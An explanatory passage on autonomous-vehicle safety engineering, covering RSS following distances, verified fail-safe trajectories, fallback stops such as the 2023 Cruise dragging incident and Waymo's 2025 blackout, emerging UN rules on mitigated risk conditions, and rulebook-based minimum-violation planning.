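RSS also defines a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. The rear car may continue for the response time, without exceeding the assumed acceleration, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this will never hit the car in front if the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed that no collisions occur in the direction of travel, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions.

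When many cars are nearby, the software can calculate an acceleration limit for each one and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this method would fail if they added a seemingly helpful rule that a driver should speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. The car might then have to speed up for the driver behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

### Who chooses the numbers?

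The proof holds for any values of the parameters, but the distance depends heavily on them.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Own minimum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 |
| Response time of 0.3 seconds instead of 1 | 34.1 |
| Front car's maximum braking of 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 |
| Front car stops instantly | 81.5 |

Raising the rear car's minimum braking from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the gap by about 20 metres. If every car is 4.5 metres long, a lane's capacity rises from about 1,180 to about 1,760 cars an hour. But the rear car must then be able to brake at 6 m/s² whenever necessary, including on a wet road, and the people inside and behind it must cope with the harder stop.

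The assumption about the front car involves a similar trade-off. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model assumed 8, it stops in 5 fewer metres. A rear car that kept exactly 56.5 metres away, and reacted and braked only as well as the model's worst case, would hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the gap required would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes the related point that RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts.

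IEEE, an international association of engineers, has standardised part of this problem. Its standard, IEEE 2846-2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in certain scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian near a car's path. The pedestrian could jump sideways into the road at any moment, but drivers usually rely on their experience of what pedestrians do.

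IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the web page of the standard's working group, also describes a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024. The guide covers ways to find and validate values for the assumptions under different performance targets, but someone still has to choose the target. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, with the same exclusions.

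### Fail-safe motion planning

A following distance is little help when a pedestrian steps out or another car turns across the road. In Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the car instead prepares a complete emergency manoeuvre for its current situation, and renews it continually as it drives. Each cycle has five steps:

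1. The ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, assuming that other road users will do what is most likely.
2. A prediction program works out every place that they could legally occupy at each future moment.
3. The verifier finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car could still avoid all those places.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory. The car brakes if that is enough and otherwise swerves into the next lane. The trajectory must end in a state that can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
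5. The car accepts the first part of the proposed path only together with the fail-safe trajectory that follows it.

The next cycle normally produces a new verified plan before the car reaches the emergency part of the old one. If it does not, the car continues with the old plan, which already ends safely. The proof is by induction, as in RSS, but it covers whole manoeuvres: the car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe, and each cycle leaves it with a verified plan to follow.

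Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series and report that the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with one designed to drive dangerously, which chose random speeds and weaved. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy car, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped it just short. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW moved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any of the experiments. Verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in these three cases.

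The experiments show that a real car can follow the emergency trajectories, even when its main planner is useless. They are weaker evidence about busy traffic, because the obstacles were foam or simulated. To find out how often the system would intervene in busy traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019. They later ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver as the planner.

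In the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks produced a verified fail-safe trajectory. The other 101 (1.6%) would have triggered the emergency trajectory already stored.

| Reason for the intervention | Number of checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
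| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The drives lasted about 23 minutes on average, so the software made several checks a second, and one incident could cause many of the failures. A single vehicle entering a car park caused all seven failures in the last row. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff think that passengers would not have noticed this immediately. They could not test this, or how drivers behind would have reacted, because the software was not controlling the car.

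Most of the unjustified interventions happened because the software did not account for right of way. It predicted that oncoming vehicles would turn across the car's path when they were supposed to wait. Adding the right-of-way rules would prevent many of these interventions, but the car would then be less prepared for a driver who turns anyway.

The verifier does not depend on how the planner works, so it can also supervise planners that are hard to inspect. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same approach to driving decisions made by a large language model. It computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, so the car can always move to a state that stays safe. The guarantee again holds only if other road users behave according to the assumed traffic rules and models of motion.

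### Hidden traffic and perception errors

Like the rule checkers, a verified plan depends on correct sensor readings. To allow for uncertain measurements, Pek and Althoff enlarge the area that an obstacle might occupy, but they assume the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

Hidden road users are easier to handle, because a car can detect which areas its sensors cannot cover. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV blocked a Waymo vehicle's view of another road user. The injuries were minor, and the official reports did not assign blame.

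The researchers simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car wants to travel at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Allowing for a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling slower than about 11 m/s. They compared three planners:

- One that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest.
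- One with a safety filter added afterwards drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car. If the road was clear, it accelerated quickly until the filter intervened again.
- One that took the filter into account while planning slowed down early, and could still stop if a car appeared.

The last two planners were equally safe in this test, but only the third drove smoothly. A guaranteed fallback therefore does not ensure smooth driving if the main planner does not account for it. The evidence comes from one simulated lane with perfect perception of everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a margin of the visible area as hidden to allow for sensor errors. This might help with objects near the edge of the view, but not with an object that the software misses at the centre.

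### Road users who break the law

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others will follow common-sense rules. Their own method also relies on lawful behaviour, although they state the assumptions in a form that authorities could inspect and change. They reply that the prediction can adjust when a particular road user misbehaves. If a collision still happens, the manufacturer can show that someone else broke the rules.

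That may settle who is responsible, but it does not protect the people in the car. Illegal driving also does not seem rare, judging by the German recordings that Maierhofer's group checked. The guarantee also depends on the numbers used in the prediction. Pek and Althoff assumed in their tests that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, but a running child can easily exceed that.

If a car prepared for everything physically possible, the area it had to avoid would grow so quickly that it would often have no path left. Designers therefore have to decide which violations are common or serious enough to plan for, and their choice affects pedestrians as well as passengers.

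### When nothing passes the check

Some recent systems can run out of verified options. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks candidate trajectories before a car may follow them, and brakes cautiously if none is acceptable. The braking does not have to pass the same check, so it does not carry the same assurance. *Mosaic* (2026) also exempts its last resort, an emergency stop, from verification. It increased the braking from 4.05 to 8 m/s² because the lower value was a threshold for passenger comfort. From 15 m/s, this shortens the stopping distance from about 28 metres to 14.

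In the guarantee that Pek and Althoff describe, the car verifies its fallback before it needs it. Braking hard is often sensible when nothing better is available, but it does not provide that guarantee. Even a system that verifies its fallback in advance may end up without one if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

A filter is less likely to fail if it has several backups to choose from. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback manoeuvres at once and builds its constraint from one that works. In simulations that included corridors, drones and motorways with changing grip, it failed less often than filters with a single backup, and its calculations took only milliseconds on average. It was also tested on a wheeled robot among pedestrians. Xiao and colleagues instead relax the less important rules first when a car cannot satisfy them all.

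### The cost of caution

A car that stays parked satisfies most definitions of safety, so a safety guarantee is little evidence that the car is useful. Making the fallback more comfortable can make a car too cautious. As Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer explain in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), a gentler emergency stop takes longer, so the car must predict further ahead, and the area that other road users might occupy grows. The car then has to switch to its fallback more often, or drive more cautiously to avoid doing so. Orzechowski et al. chose braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

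Local safety can also conflict with the purpose of a trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that most filters check for collisions and similar dangers, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget, so a vehicle could pass every safety check and still get stuck.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of fallbacks for robots with no acceptable action. The robot first tries a stop that engineers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range. If necessary, it then backs up to an earlier state, plans again with more options, and finally asks a human to take control. The paper also recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time, which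 can itself be dangerous in traffic.

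## When is stopping the wrong default?

Most fallbacks for road vehicles end with the vehicle stopped. How safe that is depends on where the vehicle stops, who is near it and how long it stays. In October 2023, for example, a driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after a collision, then drove on towards the roadside with a person underneath it. In December 2025, driverless taxis in the same city waited at junctions they could probably have crossed.

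### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

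The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, reported in January 2024 that the software had registered a collision but misclassified it as a side impact because it had tracked the pedestrian inaccurately. After a side impact, the car's default was to clear the traffic lane. A camera on the left of the car had the pedestrian's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking.

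Clearing the lane is usually a better fallback than stopping in it, and most critics of driverless cars that block traffic want them to do it more. A collision changes the comparison because someone may be under the car. Let R be the expected harm from standing in the lane, H the harm from driving with someone under the car, and p the probability that someone is there. Pulling over is better only if p is below R/H. If H is 1,000 times R, the car should move only when the probability is under 0.1%. On an ordinary trip, it is well below that. Just after the car has hit something its software cannot identify, it probably isn't, so the car should stay still until someone has looked underneath. The ratio of 1,000 is invented, but any plausible figure leads to the same advice.

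In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after collisions of this sort. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that without the change a similar crash might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a rate so low that a company could drive for years without finding the fault.

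Regulators were slow to learn about the fallback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise had also submitted a report that described the collision but left out the dragging. A year after the suspension, it admitted that the report was false and was meant to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

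### The blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, treating them as four-way stops. But the cars occasionally send requests for human confirmation, and so many arrived at once that the answers came late. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution early in its deployment, and says it worked well in smaller outages. This time the company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

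Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars were faulty, and the traffic rule was clear. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the software could handle a dark signal, but much weaker evidence of how the day went overall, because Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that blocked a lane.

### Why a harmless check fails for a fleet

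Some invented figures show how this can happen. During an outage, each moving car meets ten dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one of them. Five assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them a minute, so together they can answer 300 an hour. If no other cars are waiting, a car loses one minute an hour.

A fleet of fewer than 300 cars sends fewer than 300 requests an hour, and the assistants keep up. In a larger fleet, cars accumulate in the queue until only 300 are still moving, because 300 moving cars produce exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer. All the others are standing. In general,

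W = N − μ/r

where W is the number of cars standing, N is the size of the fleet, μ is the number of requests that the assistants can answer in an hour and r is the number that each moving car sends in an hour. The formula applies once the assistants are overloaded. The wait is then W/μ hours.

| Cars in the fleet | Cars standing at any moment | Time each request takes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 2 | 1 minute |
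| 200 | about 4 | just over 1 minute |
| 400 | 100 | 20 minutes |
| 800 | 500 | 1 hour 40 minutes |

From the second row to the third, the fleet doubles but the number of cars standing rises 25-fold. The queue takes time to build. In the fleet of 800, about 315 cars would be standing after an hour and 475 after three hours, so a short outage might cause little trouble. That fits Waymo's experience of smaller outages.

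The risk of overload isn't visible on ordinary days either. If each car normally needs help once every 20 hours, 800 cars send 40 requests an hour and the five assistants are busy only 13% of the time, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the control room is overstaffed. During the outage, requests from every car rise twentyfold at the same time.

The company could double the number of assistants, or have the cars request help half as often. Either change would reduce the number of stopped cars to 200 of the 800, which would still be a traffic jam. Waymo chose to reduce the need for requests, and began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could treat a dark signal as part of a known power cut and proceed "more decisively".

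Another option is a time limit, after which a waiting car goes ahead under the four-way-stop rule. With a limit of two minutes, no more than about 26 of the 800 cars would be waiting at once, but about three in five requests would go unanswered. A company that can accept this has in effect decided that the cars did not need the check at dark signals. Otherwise, it needs to take cars off the road before the queue grows, while there is still room to park them.

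The calculation assumes that the cars wait in separate places, but on a street they block one another, as photographs from the blackout showed. If three taxis stand in line and an assistant answers the third, none can move until someone answers the first. Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars before others, which is difficult if the company's software handles each vehicle independently. He also suspects that developers generally have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, so that delays grow by more than the staff shortage would explain.

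Smith calls that explanation speculation and offers two others. The power cut may have disrupted wireless networks, so the cars could not get help. Or the assistants may have answered with suggestions that the cars' software rejected as unsafe. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the explanation about queues, though it doesn't rule out the others. The right remedy depends on the cause, since extra assistants would not help a car with no connection.

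### A floor under the minimal risk condition

A car waiting at a dark signal has stopped but may not have reached a minimal risk condition (MRC), and this distinction affects how the law and the industry classify it. In Smith's view, a system that keeps moving safely or reaches an MRC while it waits for help belongs at Level 4. One that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

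Smith had already argued for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition (MRC) in a 2022 article for Stanford CIS. Under SAE International's definition, the MRC varies with the type of failure and the abilities of the system. Smith proposed dividing the MRC into an "attainable" and an "expected" condition. The attainable condition is the best state the vehicle can reach with its automated driving system (ADS) in its current state. The expected condition is the state the vehicle should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the ADS. He illustrated the difference with three Level 4 vehicles.

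| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In lane | In lane | No |
| Blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | In lane | In lane | No |
| Collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | In lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

After the car hits the deer, stopping in its lane may be the right choice, because it cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Smith would still record this as a failure of the ADS. His minimum standard is a stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. A designer who leaves out an adequate backup power supply must therefore meet the same standard when the main supply fails.

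He mainly argues that the existing definition is circular. If an MRC is whatever state a system can reach, then a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches its MRC and so qualifies as Level 4, which is defined by reliably reaching an MRC. Yet the textbook example of a Level 3 feature is one that stops in its lane when the driver fails to take over. The two levels can't be distinguished without a minimum standard for what counts as an MRC.

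People also stop in the road when they have a heart attack or when a deer blinds them, but Smith argues that engineers can prepare an ADS for the loss of a sensor, whereas nobody can redesign people. He concedes that it can be hard to say where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator might belong to either, and in a vehicle designed for automation from the start, the two may be inseparable. A manufacturer could then argue about how to classify a part instead of how good the stop was.

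The floor suits the blackout well, because both the roads and the vehicles would have allowed something better than standing in a junction. It would not have helped in the Cruise case, where the car was already heading for the kind of place the floor requires but lacked the information to move there safely. A complete standard would also need to specify what a vehicle must confirm before it sets off, and how long it may stand while it does so.

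### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The first global rules on driverless vehicles are looser. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

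Adoption by the forum did not bring the rules into force. The United Nations (2026) still described No. 185 as a draft in a notice of 30 July. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. No. 26 depends on national action. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it, but may notify the forum that it cannot.

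Both texts refer to a "mitigated" risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafters were still updating the wording in May 2026, when they replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in some tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Minimal" implies that no available state carries less risk, whereas "mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been.

The weaker meaning came before the new term. In January 2020, the definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, the purpose of the state was only "to reduce the risk of a crash". The new term is more accurate, since no car can prove that it has found the safest spot on the street, but it also makes a poor spot easier to defend. Smith calls the prospect of SAE International making the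 same change unfortunate, and a weaker term does make his minimum standard harder to argue for.

### Which stops do the UN rules accept?

A guidance document explains how to apply the regulations but adds no obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of wording proposed for the document in July 2026, a vehicle in a mitigated risk condition should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The regulations do not prescribe an end state, and the guidance gives as examples stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

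These examples appear side by side, but Smith wanted a hierarchy in which stopping in the lane would need a reason that stopping on the shoulder would not. The drafters left the matter open partly because they had not finished discussing it. In April, an expert group recommended omitting the explanation until the next phase of work, because it had not fully explored how vehicles with a person ready to take over would differ from those without one.

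Other parts of the framework come closer to setting a minimum requirement. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE International proposes that a vehicle leaving the conditions it was built for must aim to stop "in a safe location complying with traffic rules", whether or not it has a fallback user. That would rule out many stops in live lanes. However, SAE International observed in another submission, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location. Manufacturers also have no duty to report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in such a place, or any conflicts with other road users while it is stopped there.

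In July, the drafters removed references to the chosen stopping place from the guidance on reporting failures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they agreed to revisit cases in which that place may have contributed to a later collision, and decided to give no guidance on reporting when a vehicle needed remote help to get through a situation. Regulators may therefore have trouble collecting comparable figures on the events that caused the jams in San Francisco.

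The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, but almost any driving makes someone else adjust. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal which therefore clarifies that a vehicle may join from an on-ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, all of which a human driver would do. A human driver would not wait 20 minutes for a control room, and a car that does so seems a good candidate for unreasonable disruption. It is less clear whether a one-minute wait would count, and the examples do not settle it.

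Much depends on the manufacturer's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to a co-chair of the drafting group, the regulations rely more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This helps with fallbacks, because a fixed test can cover only a few of the circumstances in which a vehicle might have to stop. But two manufacturers could defend different defaults for the same street, and the people who share it would have no simple rule to refer to.

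The guidance is not final either. The forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, governments have begun to propose changes for the next phase:

- Canada wants to replace the term "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions", and to add a requirement that the ADS select a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. A system that simply brakes wherever it happens to be would find this harder to satisfy.
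- The United Kingdom has raised the possibility of requirements for how a vehicle performs when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The blackout would be an obvious test case.
- The United Kingdom has also listed open questions about how to define the condition, assess its risk and decide what the manufacturer owes afterwards.

GlobalAutoRegs lists these British papers as relevant to both regulations. The successor group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on remote assistance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

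Remote support could become more of a bottleneck in the meantime. Another British proposal would let manufacturers rely on remote intervention to meet their duty to respond to instructions from police officers and other road-safety agents. This seems sensible on a normal day, but in a blackout officers direct traffic at many junctions, so the same control room would receive requests for help with their instructions as well as requests about dark signals.

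### The case for stopping in the lane

A strict ban on stopping in traffic would sometimes make things worse. In Smith's examples, a car with a broken driveshaft has to stop where it is, and a car on an impassable road might hit something if it tried to reach the shoulder. Even the car that has hit a deer should stop where it is, although its designers should have given it a better option. Stopping in the lane is also easier for a damaged system, which only has to brake along the path it was already following. To pull over, it may have to cross a cycle lane or another stream of traffic while its sensors are faulty.

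Stopping in a lane is hazardous, but it may be safer than handing control to a driver who isn't ready. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council have proposed that a vehicle should fall back to a mitigated risk condition when its user has too little time to take over safely.

Braking without looking is harder to defend. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. Their argument draws on earlier work in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe.

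Their newer paper deals with a problem that can arise when a car asks for help. An automated car reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle, and a remote driver starts to drive it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades. The driver can no longer control the car, and the ADS cannot be relied on to stop it safely because it is outside its operational design domain (ODD). The car might run into workers, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it.

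Brettin and colleagues propose defining the ODD of remote driving by the vehicle's ability to stop safely without help. A separate, dedicated onboard system would have to be able to reach an adequate MRC at every point of the route. If it could not do so inside a construction site, the remote driver would not be allowed to take the car in. This applies the logic of verified fallbacks to communication, since nobody can guarantee the radio link and the fallback therefore has to work without it. The paper demonstrates the idea with a worked example, so it is not yet known how many real construction sites such a system could handle.

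Some vehicles may not need to stop at all. Kröger and Brettin describe research on "restricted ODDs", in which a vehicle with reduced abilities carries on within a narrower version of its ODD. A separate concept, the "μ-ODD", covers infrequent situations that a vehicle can handle only with more limited capabilities, for example by driving more slowly when it is freezing. They also mention a proposal to judge whether an MRC is acceptable by how often vehicles resort to the manoeuvre, how risky the position is and how readily someone can resolve the situation. In the queue example, the default was acceptable for the small fleet but bad for the large one because each situation took longer to resolve. The position of the cars and the share of signals at which they asked for help were the same in both fleets.

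### Getting moving again

Most research on fallbacks covers only what happens until the vehicle stops. Kröger and Brettin, who studied privately owned cars, found that the law mostly has the same limit. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a person on board or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The rules don't cover what to do if the cause persists, or if the car has lost only some of its capabilities, such as backup power.

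Under German law, the operator reviews the manoeuvres that the stationary car proposes and accepts one, or suggests another if the car requests one. Under Swiss law, only a driver who is physically present may move the car if the ADS cannot leave the MRC by itself. ISO 23793-1, an international standard, goes further than the EU rules and requires human interaction before any vehicle resumes its trip.

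The operator, who may have had little to do for hours, must suddenly work out what is happening inside and around a distant car, possibly with incomplete data and other cars waiting. The operator then has to decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or move slowly to a better place. Staying on the shoulder has its own risks, so no option is safe by default. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely but expect them to become less common with experience. They think better on-board systems could take over some of this work, but that outside help will be indispensable at least while such vehicles are being introduced.

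A human check before every restart might have prevented the pedestrian from being dragged in San Francisco, if the operator had seen them. But across a fleet, the same check makes stopped cars queue for an operator. If 500 cars stop during an outage and five operators each take five minutes to clear a car, they can release 60 cars an hour, and the last car will start moving more than eight hours after the first.

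## What should a vehicle do when it cannot keep every rule?

On a road with a solid centre line, a car comes up behind a slow cyclist. The lane is too narrow to pass with proper clearance, so the car must squeeze past, cross the line or stay behind. Lawmakers can settle some conflicts like this with an explicit exception, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing one for every combination of rules that might conflict is often intractable. Designers therefore also need a general method for deciding which rule the vehicle should break. Planning this way is called minimum-violation planning.

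### Rulebooks

The best-known method comes from the self-driving company nuTonomy. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define a rulebook as a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations.

The way a rule scores violations affects how a car behaves when it has to break that rule. Suppose a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. A car that has to speed briefly then can't improve its score by slowing down again. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner gives a better score. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows as much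 as it can. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when every option is terrible.

One rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or they can be incomparable, meaning the rulebook has no ranking between them. Mathematicians call such an ordering a pre-order. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule.

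In the cyclist example, the clearance score is how many metres the car falls short of the required gap, and the line score is how far over the line it goes, in metres. The progress score runs from 0 for no delay to 1 for staying behind the cyclist the whole way. The figures are invented.

| Option | Cyclist clearance | Line | Progress | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: squeeze past | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
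| B: cross the line | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C: wait behind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

If the car minimises the sum, it chooses A and passes the cyclist 30 centimetres too close. If it instead applies strict priority in the order of the columns, it rejects A because B and C both give full clearance, then chooses C over B because C stays behind the line. This is lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. If progress ranks above staying behind the line, the car chooses B.

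Because the scores are the same each time, the order of the rules determines whether the car crowds the cyclist, crosses the line or holds up the traffic behind it, which makes the order itself a norm.

If clearance ranks first and the other two rules are incomparable, B and C both beat A but neither beats the other, so the developer may choose between them. If the line and progress rules rank equally, the developer may merge them into a single score. With equal weights, the car crosses the line. If the line rule has more than 1.5 times the weight of the progress rule, the car waits. A developer who ranks the rules may therefore still need to weight some of them.

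Developers can refine a rulebook by ranking rules that were incomparable, merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues proved that none of these steps reverses a strict preference in the original rulebook. A regulator could therefore rank clearance above the other two rules and be sure that no manufacturer's refinement would lead a car to choose option A. Different makes of car might still choose differently between B and C.

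In 2019, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. The team estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

### An order that accepts a harder crash

One of the team's experiments shows how much can depend on a single priority. The team gave the planning software false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

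When all collisions counted alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. Censi and colleagues then made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than collisions caused by others. With this ranking, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which meant a harder impact but kept the car from being at fault. They present the ranking as capturing the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

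### Relaxing the least important rule first

A rulebook ranks outcomes but does not generate steering and braking commands. Xiao and colleagues generate them by enforcing each rule with a control barrier function. They sort the rules into classes and rank every class above or below every other, so no rules are incomparable. The algorithm then works upwards:

1. It looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule.
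2. If there is none, it relaxes the lowest class and penalises the size of any violation.
3. If that fails, it relaxes the second-lowest class instead, then both together, and then moves on to the third class.

It never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking. The number of combinations doubles with each added class, so three classes can require eight attempts and ten can require more than a thousand.

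The researchers tested the method in three simulated street scenes with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest and minimum speed ranked lowest. Lane keeping and comfort shared the class just above minimum speed. Violation scores ran from 0 to 1.

In the first scene, the car had to pass a moving vehicle, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It could not keep every clearance at the minimum speed, because the required clearances grew with speed. Slowing down let it keep them all, with a score of 0.539 on the minimum-speed rule. Slowing down also worked in the second scene, which had more parked vehicles and pedestrians, and the score on that rule was 0.646.

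In the third case, someone had just got out of a parked vehicle. The algorithm again relaxed only the minimum speed, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This was correct under the chosen order, but Xiao and colleagues thought it "might not be a desirable behavior". They in effect overrode their own order by relaxing the next class of rules as well, and the car drove round the vehicle, scoring 0.058 on lane keeping and 0.359 on minimum speed.

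The method can also grade a trajectory after the fact, rejecting it if the algorithm finds a better one. In the third scene, it rejected a hand-drawn trajectory that scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping. The replacement kept the clearance but scored 0.028 on lane keeping and 0.742 on minimum speed. The researchers acknowledge that failing a trajectory whenever a slightly better one exists could make the failure rate too high, and they suggest a "provisional pass" that would trigger further investigation.

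This version assumes that the movements of all other road users are known in advance. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, by Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), adds an online version that uses only what the car can sense. The online version activates a rule when the car detects the road users that the rule concerns.

### When a tiny gain outweighs a large loss

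Under strict priority, even the smallest violation of a higher-ranked rule outweighs any violation of a lower-ranked one. Suppose the lane is slightly wider, so that a car squeezing past the cyclist would be only 1 millimetre short of the required gap. Passing would score 0.001, 0 and 0. With clearance ranked first, the car would still wait, even if the delay were an hour. Halder and colleagues give a similar example with two costs, in which 3.005 and 100 rank ahead of 3.006 and 2.

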